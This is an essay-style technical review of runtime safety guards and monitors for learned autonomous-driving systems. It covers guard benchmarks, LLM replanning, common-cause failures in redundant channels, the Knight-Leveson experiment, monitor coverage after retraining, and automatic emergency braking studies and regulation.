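In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) used this test on TransFuser v6, a network that drives with cameras, lidar and radar. They call their guard *neuro-symbolic* because it applies explicit rules to a neural network's commands. Four rules, on obstacles, speed limits, red lights and pedestrians, restrict the throttle or require braking, and a fifth limits steering at high speed. The guard executes the permitted command closest to the network's own.

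The obstacle rule considers only objects near the network's planned path, so that the vehicle does not brake for every parked car. Radar can trigger the rule even if the network does not recognise the object. But the guard gets most of its information from the network's outputs, so it would fail Koopman's malicious-doer test.

On the unfamiliar routes, the results were as follows:

| Share of runs | Network alone | With the guard | Absolute change | Relative change |
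|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 70.7% | 81.3% | +10.6 points | +15% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% | −3.3 points | −53% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% | −7.3 points | −49% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% | −1.4 points | −30% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% | +19.7 points | +27% |

The paper's main results, 15% more success and up to 53% fewer safety-critical collisions, are relative changes. Each underlying rate comes from 300 runs, so the 53% is a drop from 19 runs with a pedestrian collision to 9.

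Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues note that the guard cannot produce a safe trajectory if the planner never proposed one. In one scene the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, so the guard could only stop the car, which stayed there until time ran out.

On the familiar routes, success fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive, another simulated test with situations the network knew well, it fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many routes failed, although Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the network's competence as largely preserved. If the guard raised success by 10.6 percentage points on unfamiliar routes and lowered it by 4.2 on familiar ones, it would increase total successful trips only when more than about 28% of routes were unfamiliar. It could still be worthwhile below that level, because a timeout is usually far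 less harmful than hitting a pedestrian.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as entirely different outcomes. This is reasonable for a car waiting behind an obstacle on an empty street, but a stop that blocks an ambulance can also lead to a death.

A designer might reduce needless caution by letting the guard's margin vary. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) bases the margin on the network's confidence. High confidence gives the network more freedom where the guard's assumptions hold, and low confidence makes the guard more cautious where they don't. In preliminary simulations of a one-tenth-scale racing car, this method combined the strengths of permissive and cautious guards. The extra caution helps only if the network's confidence is low in the situations where the guard's model is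 wrong.

### Safe commands that make a trip impossible

A command can pass every check on the next few seconds and still cause trouble later. An electric car with a low battery can safely drive past the last charging station and run out of charge on the motorway half an hour later.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests a checker for route commands. A simulated car has to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The researchers deliberately introduced faults into the commands that could make the car fail any of these requirements. The checker predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the trip.

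Over 108 runs, the predictive checker raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. A simplex checker that tested only driving safety left the rate at 44% and detected none of the trips that had become impossible. Another monitor, which checked the state of the trip but did not look ahead, had a detection rate of 41% but did not improve success because it often raised the alarm too late. In a test of 36 runs where a learned policy supplied the commands, the predictive checker raised success from 28% to 75%.

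The success rate was 52% when the checker looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead, with almost no gain beyond that. On trips without faults, the checker wrongly rejected 1% of good commands at one step, 8% at four, 11% at six and 2% at eight, so these small tests do not establish how the false rejection rate depends on how far ahead it looks.

In all 30 runs that failed with the predictive checker, the fallback had taken over but could not prevent the failure, because it could only follow the lane and slow down. The checker detected the problem late or not at all in 9 of these runs. In the other 21, it detected the problem in time, but the car had no adequate response.

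### Handing control back

After an intervention, the learned driver has to continue from wherever the backup controller left the car. Suppose it was trained on data from people who start steering around a parked van 30 metres before reaching it. If the backup controller stops the car 3 metres behind the van, the training data may include few examples of driving on from there. The learned driver may then stay put, or propose the same path the checker just rejected.

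*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. The situations a robot meets after an intervention depend on the network, the guard and the surroundings together, so developers generally cannot reproduce them exactly in training. The paper recommends showing the network more varied ways to complete a task. Vitelli and colleagues similarly shifted the car's position in SafetyNet's training examples, but this sometimes led the network to plan paths that did not yield properly to oncoming traffic near traffic lights.

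Developers can also train the network with its guard switched on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which also concerns robots, uses the same guard in training and in operation so that the network learns to avoid needless overrides. But the network may come to depend on the guard, as some networks did in Phan and colleagues' pendulum tests. Changing the guard might then mean retraining the network.

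According to Kröger and Brettin, European rules allow a fully automated car to leave its minimal-risk condition only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. This confirmation does not establish whether the network can resume driving from an unusual position.

### Replanning compared with a plain stop

In these tests, guards were good at catching paths that led into obstacles or left too little room to brake. They handled another driver's sudden move less well, and they often left the car stopped with no way to continue. Replanning is meant to solve this last problem.

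*AutoAgent0* (2026) compares replanning with plain braking on the Fail2Drive routes, using the driving network SparseDriveV2. A rule-based verifier tests the network's paths. If it rejects them all, one version of the system brakes, while another uses a language model to choose a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, going around the obstacle or reversing. The verifier then tests the new path. If that path also fails, the language model receives the reasons for the rejection and tries again.

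| System | Successful runs | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Verifier with braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Verifier with braking and better scene information | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Verifier with replanning and better scene information | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Verifier with replanning and perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Adding the verifier and braking cut collisions by 79%, but slightly fewer runs succeeded. With better scene information, replanning raised success by 9.4 percentage points over braking but caused nearly three times as many collisions. Even with perfect scene information, replanning caused more than twice as many collisions as braking did with imperfect information. Some of the extra risk therefore seems to come from moving around obstacles in traffic, even when the scene information is perfect.

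Replanning helps only if the new manoeuvre is well chosen. Picking manoeuvres at random led to success in 73.0% of runs and 0.210 collisions per route, both worse than braking. Letting the language model retry without the verifier's reasons reduced success from 83.4% to 77.3%, which supports giving such feedback, as Synergistic Simplex also does.

*AutoAgent0* also reports that an RSS guard lowered the network's success from 63.8% to 55.6% on a subset of the routes. RSS requires braking regardless of how much progress the car would lose, but this guard could override the network only if its proposal got a higher score, and the score also rewarded progress. The result is therefore not a fair test of RSS as a hard limit. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the guard proposed braking, but the network's path scored higher and the car collided.

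The language models GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) and Opus 5 (Anthropic) both achieved 83.4% success, but GPT-6 Astra had slightly fewer collisions, 0.125 per route against 0.145. In one run, GPT-6 Astra misjudged the movement of a car blocking the lane. It braked and waited, detected that the blockage was not clearing, and then drove around it. Stopping first gave it time to correct the mistake, and also suits a language model that takes seconds to respond. This works well on a quiet street, but before a level crossing or in a motorway lane, the car needs an escape route before it brakes.

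## How much a checker adds to a reliability figure

Suppose a learned driver makes a dangerous mistake in one situation in 1,000, and its checker fails to recognise danger in one situation in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected mistake per million situations, which is correct only if the situations where the driver makes mistakes are no harder than usual for the checker.

Developers like to multiply the failure probabilities of separate subsystems because it would greatly reduce the testing they need to do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one dangerous sensing error per billion hours. They calculate that if three sensing subsystems vote, engineers can test each one separately on about 100,000 examples instead of testing the whole system on a billion. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate one channel,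 compared with hundreds of millions of hours for a system that fuses all its sensors first.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same argument for two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. The paper calls a direct test of 10 million hours infeasible because it would take 30 billion miles. But at the speed the paper uses, 30 miles an hour, the test would take 300 million miles, only slightly more than Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

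In Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, Amnon Shashua compares two separate subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone carried by the same person, and asks how likely both are to crash at the same time. A software bug would rarely crash both, but both would stop working if their owner fell into a lake.

### The ε² theorem and a small shared cause

In Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design, the car uses the Primary's answer if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's if not. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state a theorem about this design: if each part fails with probability at most *ε*, independently of the others, the whole fails with a probability of order *ε*². They give no proof in their presentation, but the result is easy to derive. The design can fail in two ways:

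- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its answer. The probability is *ε* × *ε*, or *ε*².
- The Guardian rejects the Primary's answer and the Fallback is wrong. The Guardian rejects a bad answer with a probability of about *ε* and a good one, by mistake, also with a probability of about *ε*. Multiplying the total of 2*ε* by the Fallback's *ε* gives 2*ε*².

The sum is about 3*ε*² (exactly 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³, the same as for a majority vote among three systems). If *ε* is 0.001, the design fails in about 3 situations per million, while the Primary alone would fail in 1,000.

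Now suppose that 5% of each part's failures have a cause that makes all three fail together. This adds 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 failures per million, and most of the benefit disappears:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Independent failures per million | Common-cause failures per million | Improvement over the Primary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 | 333 times |
| 0.3% | 3.0 | 3 | 167 times |
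| 1% | 2.9 | 10 | 77 times |
| 5% | 2.7 | 50 | 19 times |
| 20% | 1.9 | 200 | 5 times |

A 19-fold improvement is still valuable, but a developer who had assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Even a common cause behind only 0.3% of failures doubles the rate calculated under independence.

Making the parts more reliable helps less than the theorem suggests. If *ε* falls by a factor of 10, the rate of independent failures falls by a factor of 100, but the rate of common-cause failures falls only by a factor of 10. If 5% of failures are common-cause, each part would have to be about 17 times more reliable to bring the total failure rate back to 3 per million, and demonstrating that reliability would take about 17 times as much testing.

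### Why the driver and checker fail together

Some common causes are physical, such as mud covering a sensor that both parts use or a power fault that shuts down both computers. Others come from the information used in the design. Both parts may use the same outdated map, learn from training data that contain no overturned trucks, or follow a requirement that omits people crossing away from a crosswalk. ASIL decomposition requires engineers to look for shared faults. They should find the mud and power problems this way but may miss the gap in the training data.

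Two systems can also fail together when they share only their driving environment. Suppose 1% of situations occur in fog, and the driver and the checker each fail in 9% of foggy situations and 0.01% of clear ones, or about one in 1,000 overall. Suppose also that their failures are independent within each type of weather. Both then fail together in about 81 situations per million, almost all of them in fog. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give about one per million.

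This happens because about 90% of the driver's failures occur in fog, where the checker is also weak. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe the general rule that the probability of two channels both failing is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same situations are difficult for both.

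The covariance can also be negative. If the checker worked well in fog but failed in 9% of situations in tunnels, and tunnels were as common as fog, the checker and the driving function would fail together only about 0.2 times per million, a fifth of the rate if they failed independently. Different sensors are therefore worth having even if nobody can show that they fail independently, but the benefit depends on the conditions in which each one is weak.

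*The Safety Shell* reports that, in simulation, an error shared by two redundant channels increased collisions in three of the architectures tested, because both channels had a wrong model of the surroundings. The cars still avoided collisions in two of the seven tests, and adding a third channel let them keep driving more often.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) is more reassuring. It gives the driving policy, including its safety monitors, one failure rate for hazards that perception detects correctly and an equal or higher rate for those it misses. In one set of simulations, the policy failed between 1 and 10 times per million after correct detection, and this rate largely determined the car's safety because perception seldom failed. But that result depends on the failure rates used. If perception failed once in 1,000 situations and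 the policy then failed 5% of the time, this would add 50 failures per million, far more than the 1 to 10 from correctly detected hazards.

### Measuring the overlap

Engineers rarely measure dependence directly, and an example from Werling and colleagues shows why. Camera, lidar and radar channels are tested on 1,000 pedestrian encounters. One channel misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the car brakes when at least two channels detect the pedestrian, and the channels fail independently, the estimated failure rate is 1.1 per 100,000 encounters. Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this "first analysis", and their framework includes a separate step for dependent performance.

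Suppose heavy rain at night made two channels fail together in one encounter in 10,000. The system would then fail at ten times the calculated rate, but a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no joint failures. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters, engineers would need about 300,000 encounters without one. Proving independence by testing therefore requires the data that engineers hoped to avoid collecting by assuming independence.

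In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability. They also argue that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

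Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) gives the full account of the classic experiment on independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

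Most of the programs were very reliable. Twenty-three gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The overlap in failures varied greatly between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of them, though less than one shared failure would be expected if the programs failed independently. But more than three quarters of the 162 pairs that combined a program from each university never failed on the same test. Redundancy was therefore often very useful, but an engineer could not tell from the average benefit which kind of pair a car had.

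Different programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed such faults and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent them.

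Supporters of redundant programming criticized the experiment, and its designers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The designers had already acknowledged that the result covered one small problem and did not show that redundancy was useless. Language models have revived the question by making it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. The lower cost removes one objection to redundancy but does not make the versions fail independently.

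A checker that only calculates stopping distances differs from a learned driver much more than these 27 programs differed from one another, so it seems natural to expect fewer shared mistakes. Popov and Strigini (2010) caution in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that people once found it just as natural to expect separately written programs to fail independently.

### A checker that may be perfect

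Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is valid. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

They call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Engineers cannot be certain of this, but they can estimate the probability that the channel is imperfect. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails in a given situation, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

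1. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple channel contains a fault says nothing about whether the complex one will fail in this particular situation. The probability of system failure is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B.

In the fog example, a failure by the driver was a sign of fog, which made a failure by the checker more likely. But whether the checker's design contains a fault does not depend on the weather, so the probability of such a fault can be multiplied by the probability that the driver fails.

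If a learned driver makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the expected rate of uncaught mistakes is at most one in 100,000 hours. This rate is an average over engineers' uncertainty about whether the checker is perfect, so a fleet may not experience it. If every car has the same checker, there is a 99% chance that it never misses a mistake, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and uncaught mistakes could happen as often as once in 1,000 hours per car.

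Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple channel that engineers have analysed thoroughly. The evidence could include a formal specification, a computer-checked proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. A single failure would disprove perfection, and engineers would have to replace the channel.

This result favours small checkers. Engineers could plausibly claim perfection for a stopping-distance rule, or for the 32-line program that checked lidar certificates in the experiment by Jackson's team. They could not claim it for a learned checker or a second driving stack, which will certainly make mistakes. The probability of imperfection for such systems is 1, so adding one does not improve the reliability figure the formula produces. These systems may still prevent many crashes, but to establish how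 many, developers have to measure the overlap between the checker's failures and the driving function's.

The formula must also include a term for common causes of failure. Littlewood and Rushby suggest probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for this term, 1 in 1,000 for failure of the complex channel and 1 in 100 for imperfection in the simple one. The total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 in 100,000. If both channels' figures improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

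When a monitor watches a system continuously, as in a car, the common-cause term covers shared mechanisms such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby think good design can make this term very small. They also calculate the rate of needless interventions, for which the monitor alone is responsible. They suggest that if such an intervention is dangerous, the monitor's probability of being imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as one in a million. Extensive testing without a false alarm could justify a less strict figure.

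### Perfect logic with the wrong requirement

A checker that meets its requirements perfectly can still fail to protect the system if those requirements are wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The active fuel computer was giving correct commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute this to a mistaken idea of how to judge the computers' health, which affected the requirements for both the computers and the warning system.

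They would have monitored the distribution of fuel between the tanks instead, because it relates directly to safety and would have revealed the problem earlier. Similarly, a car's checker should test whether the path ahead is clear rather than whether the learned driver's software reports that it is working.

On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the monitor worked as specified. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

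Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure of how well a monitored property represents the real danger, because the match varies from one situation to another. This severely limits their result for cars, since a checker can apply the stopping-distance formula perfectly and still receive the wrong distance in fog. The possibly-perfect argument covers the formula but not the sensor errors, which reintroduce covariance between the checker's failures and those of the driving function. Even the proof for Perception Simplex's lidar detector holds only in clear air.

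Engineers also have to estimate the two probabilities. If a learned driver fails in testing, they may doubt that they understood the requirements, and so doubt the checker too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" second channel, but beliefs about the two channels can still be dependent. One simple method is to multiply the two claimed probabilities and add the doubts about them. An engineer who is 95% sure of one claim and 90% sure of the other has doubts of 5% and 10%, and so can be at least 85% sure of the product.

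### No checker has a catch rate of its own

A checker's *coverage* is the share of the driver's dangerous mistakes that it catches. Popov and Strigini show that coverage is defined only for a specific driver, because different drivers make different mistakes.

Take the small checker in the earlier invented example, which stopped 99% of the driver's obstacle errors but only 5% of its errors of meaning. Suppose an update removes nine tenths of the obstacle errors. The third row shows what happens if the same update also introduces 20 new errors of meaning:

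| Driver | Obstacle errors | Errors of meaning | Share stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 900 | 100 | 90% | 104 |
| After the update | 90 | 100 | 50% | 96 |
| After the update, with new errors | 90 | 120 | 45% | 115 |

In the second row, the driver makes 81% fewer dangerous mistakes, but only 8% fewer get past the checker. In the third row, the driver is still far better than before, but the car as a whole is more dangerous.

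A developer can also get coverage wrong by averaging over all situations instead of over the driver's mistakes. In the fog example, the checker recognises danger in 99.9% of all situations but catches only 92% of the driver's mistakes, because most of those happen in fog. Popov and Strigini warn against such averages, which may make a checker look better or worse than it is.

They have a similar objection to measuring coverage with deliberately introduced software faults, because these may have little in common with real faults. The simulated tests of Perception Simplex have this weakness, because they introduced a fault by deleting a vehicle from the learned driver's list of objects.

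### More training, less help from the monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this happens with a real neural network. They trained a network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. A conventional monitor, the same for all five versions, used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. Each version drove 2,400 test scenarios. They then replayed its crashes with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds.

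Without the monitor, the first version crashed 0.95 times per kilometre in ordinary traffic, and the fifth crashed 0.29 times. Over the same training, the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor.

The comparison between the second and fifth versions is the most striking:

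| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone: version 2 → version 5 | Crashes per km, with monitor: version 2 → version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, the fifth version crashed less often than the second without the monitor but more often with it. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often without the monitor and 18% more often with it. A developer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second version and assumed it would be the same for the fifth would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

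The monitor still reduced crashes for every version, and the fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first. But the monitor was active only when a crash was about to happen, so the test could not show any harm from it. The cars also drove far worse than any that a company would put on the road. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that someone making a safety argument cannot assume such reversals never happen, not that they are common.

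### Assessing the pair after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the driver and monitor together whenever the driver changes. Engineers still need not repeat the checker's verification, which is one of the main attractions of runtime assurance, because a new network cannot invalidate the simplex proof. But retraining can change how often the driver makes mistakes where the proof's premises fail, such as in fog or behind a parked van, so the crash rate predicted for the old release does not carry over to the new one.

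Joint assessment takes more driving hours as the driver improves. Like the test of a second stack, it needs about 300 of the driver's mistakes to show a miss rate below 1%. If the driver makes one mistake every 1,000 hours, collecting 300 takes 300,000 hours. For a driver ten times better, it takes 3 million hours, and the next update may arrive long before then.

Simulation can speed this up, but developers can't rely on testing the checker against a library of old mistakes after each driver update. The checker might stop every mistake in the library, but the updated driver may no longer make them, and its new mistakes are not in the library.

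## What automatic emergency braking shows about checkers in use

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most widely used checker in driving, and it supervises human drivers. It applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not braked, or has braked too gently. The head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls AEB standard on almost all light vehicles in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026). Its record therefore covers far more ordinary driving than the tests of the other checkers described so far.

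### From a warning to full braking

A typical system works in stages:

1. Cameras, radar or both detect a vehicle or person ahead and measure the distance and the closing speed.
2. The system divides the distance by the closing speed to get the *time to collision*. At 30 metres and 15 metres per second, this is 2 seconds.
3. When the time to collision falls below a first threshold, the system warns the driver with a sound and a light.
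4. If the driver does not react, many systems brake gently.
5. If the time keeps falling, the system brakes hard. If the driver is already braking, but too weakly, it adds the missing force.
6. The driver can usually cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator firmly.

In automatic emergency braking, the human takes the place of the learned driver, and hard braking is the backup controller. But the human keeps control of the steering throughout and can override the system in the last step. For a learned driver, such a design would fail Koopman's test, which is to imagine that the doer is malicious.

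### Why the braking comes late

A simplex checker has to act while the backup controller can still prevent a crash. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) often brakes too late to prevent it, because a driver who can no longer stop in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle.

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary car. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 9 metres per second squared. To steer clear, the driver has to move 1.8 metres sideways, which takes about 0.7 seconds at 7 metres per second squared. The last column shows what happens if AEB waits until steering can no longer help:

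| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear | Collision speed if AEB waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.5 m | 6.0 m | No collision |
| 50 km/h | 13.5 m | 10.0 m | 29 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 31.9 m | 15.9 m | 61 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 48.4 m | 19.9 m | 82 km/h |

At 80 kilometres an hour, a car approaching a stationary car can no longer stop in time once it is 1.4 seconds from a collision, and can no longer swerve clear once it is 0.7 seconds away. Between those points, AEB cannot distinguish a driver who is looking at a phone from one who is about to change lanes. If it brakes at 1.4 seconds, it prevents the first driver's crash but startles the second driver unnecessarily. Waiting until 0.7 seconds avoids interrupting drivers who could still steer clear, but the first driver then hits the stationary car at 61 kilometres an hour.

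That crash still has 42% less energy than one at 80 kilometres an hour. Waiting does less harm at town speeds. At 50, braking this late removes two thirds of the energy, and at 30 the car can still stop after the last chance to swerve.

Not all real systems wait this long, and a designer can combine the approaches by braking gently at first and hard only once steering can no longer prevent a crash. But the choice between early and late braking explains much of AEB's record, including the crashes it fails to prevent.

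### How many crashes it prevents

The largest study, from January 2025, comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. The carmakers supply data on their vehicles' equipment, NHTSA supplies police crash reports, and the non-profit research organisation MITRE analyses both. An earlier PARTS study used data on about 47 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2020 and more than 12 million crashes in 13 states, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that the 2025 study added three states and three model years and more than doubled the number of vehicle models.

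NHTSA reports that vehicles with AEB had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. The share of crashes that AEB failed to prevent therefore fell from 54% to 48%, or by about a ninth, in six model years.

The benefit was much smaller for people outside cars. MITRE found that vehicles whose AEB also detects pedestrians had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people not in motor vehicles. This was the first statistically significant effect PARTS had found for this group.

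The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has reached broadly similar results for rear-end crashes. Its researcher Jessica Cicchino studied crashes from 25 states between 2017 and 2020 and found that AEB cut the rate at which pickup trucks ran into vehicles ahead by 43%. In an earlier study, published in 2022, Cicchino found that AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but found no evidence that it helped in the dark on roads without street lights.

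These studies are observational. People who buy cars with AEB may drive differently from people who don't, and researchers can only partly correct for this. The studies also count crashes, so they miss the benefit when a system reduces an 80 km/h collision to 61 km/h. Counting only pickups that hit the vehicle ahead can overstate the benefit, because it leaves out any pickup that braked unnecessarily and was hit from behind.

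Results are weaker with pedestrians partly because they can enter the car's path very late. In one of the US government's planned tests, a child-sized dummy walks out from behind parked cars at 5 kilometres an hour while a car approaches at up to 50. With the brakes described in the table, the car has to start braking about one second before it would reach the child. At that moment the child is 1.35 metres from the middle of the car's path, so if the car is 1.9 metres wide, the child is 40 centimetres outside the path and could still stop. A system that waited until the child was directly in front of the car would hit the child at about 30 kilometres an hour.

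Judging people at the kerb is therefore as hard for AEB as for any other checker, but AEB has less time to do it, and darkness makes it harder. NHTSA says that in its preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, AEB had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

### Braking for nothing

In February 2022, NHTSA opened two investigations into unexpected braking within about a week of each other. One covered some 416,000 Teslas and began with 354 complaints, none of which reported a crash or injury (Carrier Management, 2022). By the time NHTSA closed it on June 29, 2026, there were 1,182 complaints (NHTSA, *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2026). The cars also had adaptive cruise control and Autopilot, so AEB may not have caused all of the braking.

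The other investigation concerned Honda's Accord and CR-V. One owner reported that the car had stopped completely on an interstate and another vehicle had hit it, injuring two people. In April 2024 NHTSA extended the investigation from 1.7 million to about 3 million vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2024), and moved it to the stage required before the agency can demand a recall. By then there had been 2,876 complaints, Carrier Management reports, and NHTSA had counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related to the braking.

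A third investigation, into the Honda Insight and Passport, gives a better idea of the rate. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three of them alleging a crash, for an estimated 295,125 vehicles. If each vehicle had driven 12,000 miles a year for three years, that would be one report per 22 million miles and one alleged crash per 3.5 billion. Most drivers probably never report brief, harmless braking, so the true rate of needless braking must be much higher, but even the reported rate was enough for NHTSA to investigate.

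Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits, while many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. A false alarm is hard to diagnose if the car has not recorded what its sensors detected. A jury sided with Honda in a class action over phantom braking in the CR-V and Accord, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*.

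A maker can reduce the danger of a false alarm by limiting how hard or how long the car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the front one brakes on a false alarm at 9 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes to a stop, the car behind needs a gap of 55 metres to avoid hitting it. If the front car releases the brakes after one second, a gap of 16 metres is enough, and after half a second, 7 metres.

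The same limit makes the system less effective when the danger is real, because one second of braking at that rate slows the car by only 32 kilometres an hour. A maker can also switch off the function for some obstacles above a certain speed, where false alarms are most dangerous, but so are real collisions.

Honda adjusted its systems in this way in July 2026, on model year 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs. In the first version of its *Product Update* (2026), Honda told dealers that software problems might cause "unexpected vehicle deceleration". A week later, it replaced this with a statement that the update changes when or how much the car slows down, to improve the driver's experience. Honda did not mention NHTSA's investigation in either version.

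### What regulators require

In 2016, 20 US carmakers voluntarily agreed to put AEB on at least 95% of their light vehicles, and the last of them met the final goal in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The performance requirement was low, since a car could pass by slowing from 25 to 15 miles an hour (40 to 24 km/h) before hitting the target. IIHS has since introduced a harder test, with higher speeds and with a motorcycle and a semitrailer among the targets.

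In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a much stricter rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. The text in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires AEB to operate at up to 145 kilometres an hour for vehicles ahead and 73 for pedestrians. In the tests, which use lower speeds, the car must not touch the target at all:

| Target | Car's speed, driver does not brake | Car's speed, driver brakes too gently | Light |
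|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h | Day |
| Car braking ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Not tested | Day, some in the dark |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Not tested | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Not tested | Day and dark |
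| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Not tested | Day and dark |

To pass the 80 km/h test, a car with the brakes in the earlier example must brake at least 1.4 seconds before the collision, twice as early as a system that waits until steering can no longer avoid the crash. The rule therefore makes AEB prevent more crashes, but also makes it brake when an attentive driver might still have swerved.

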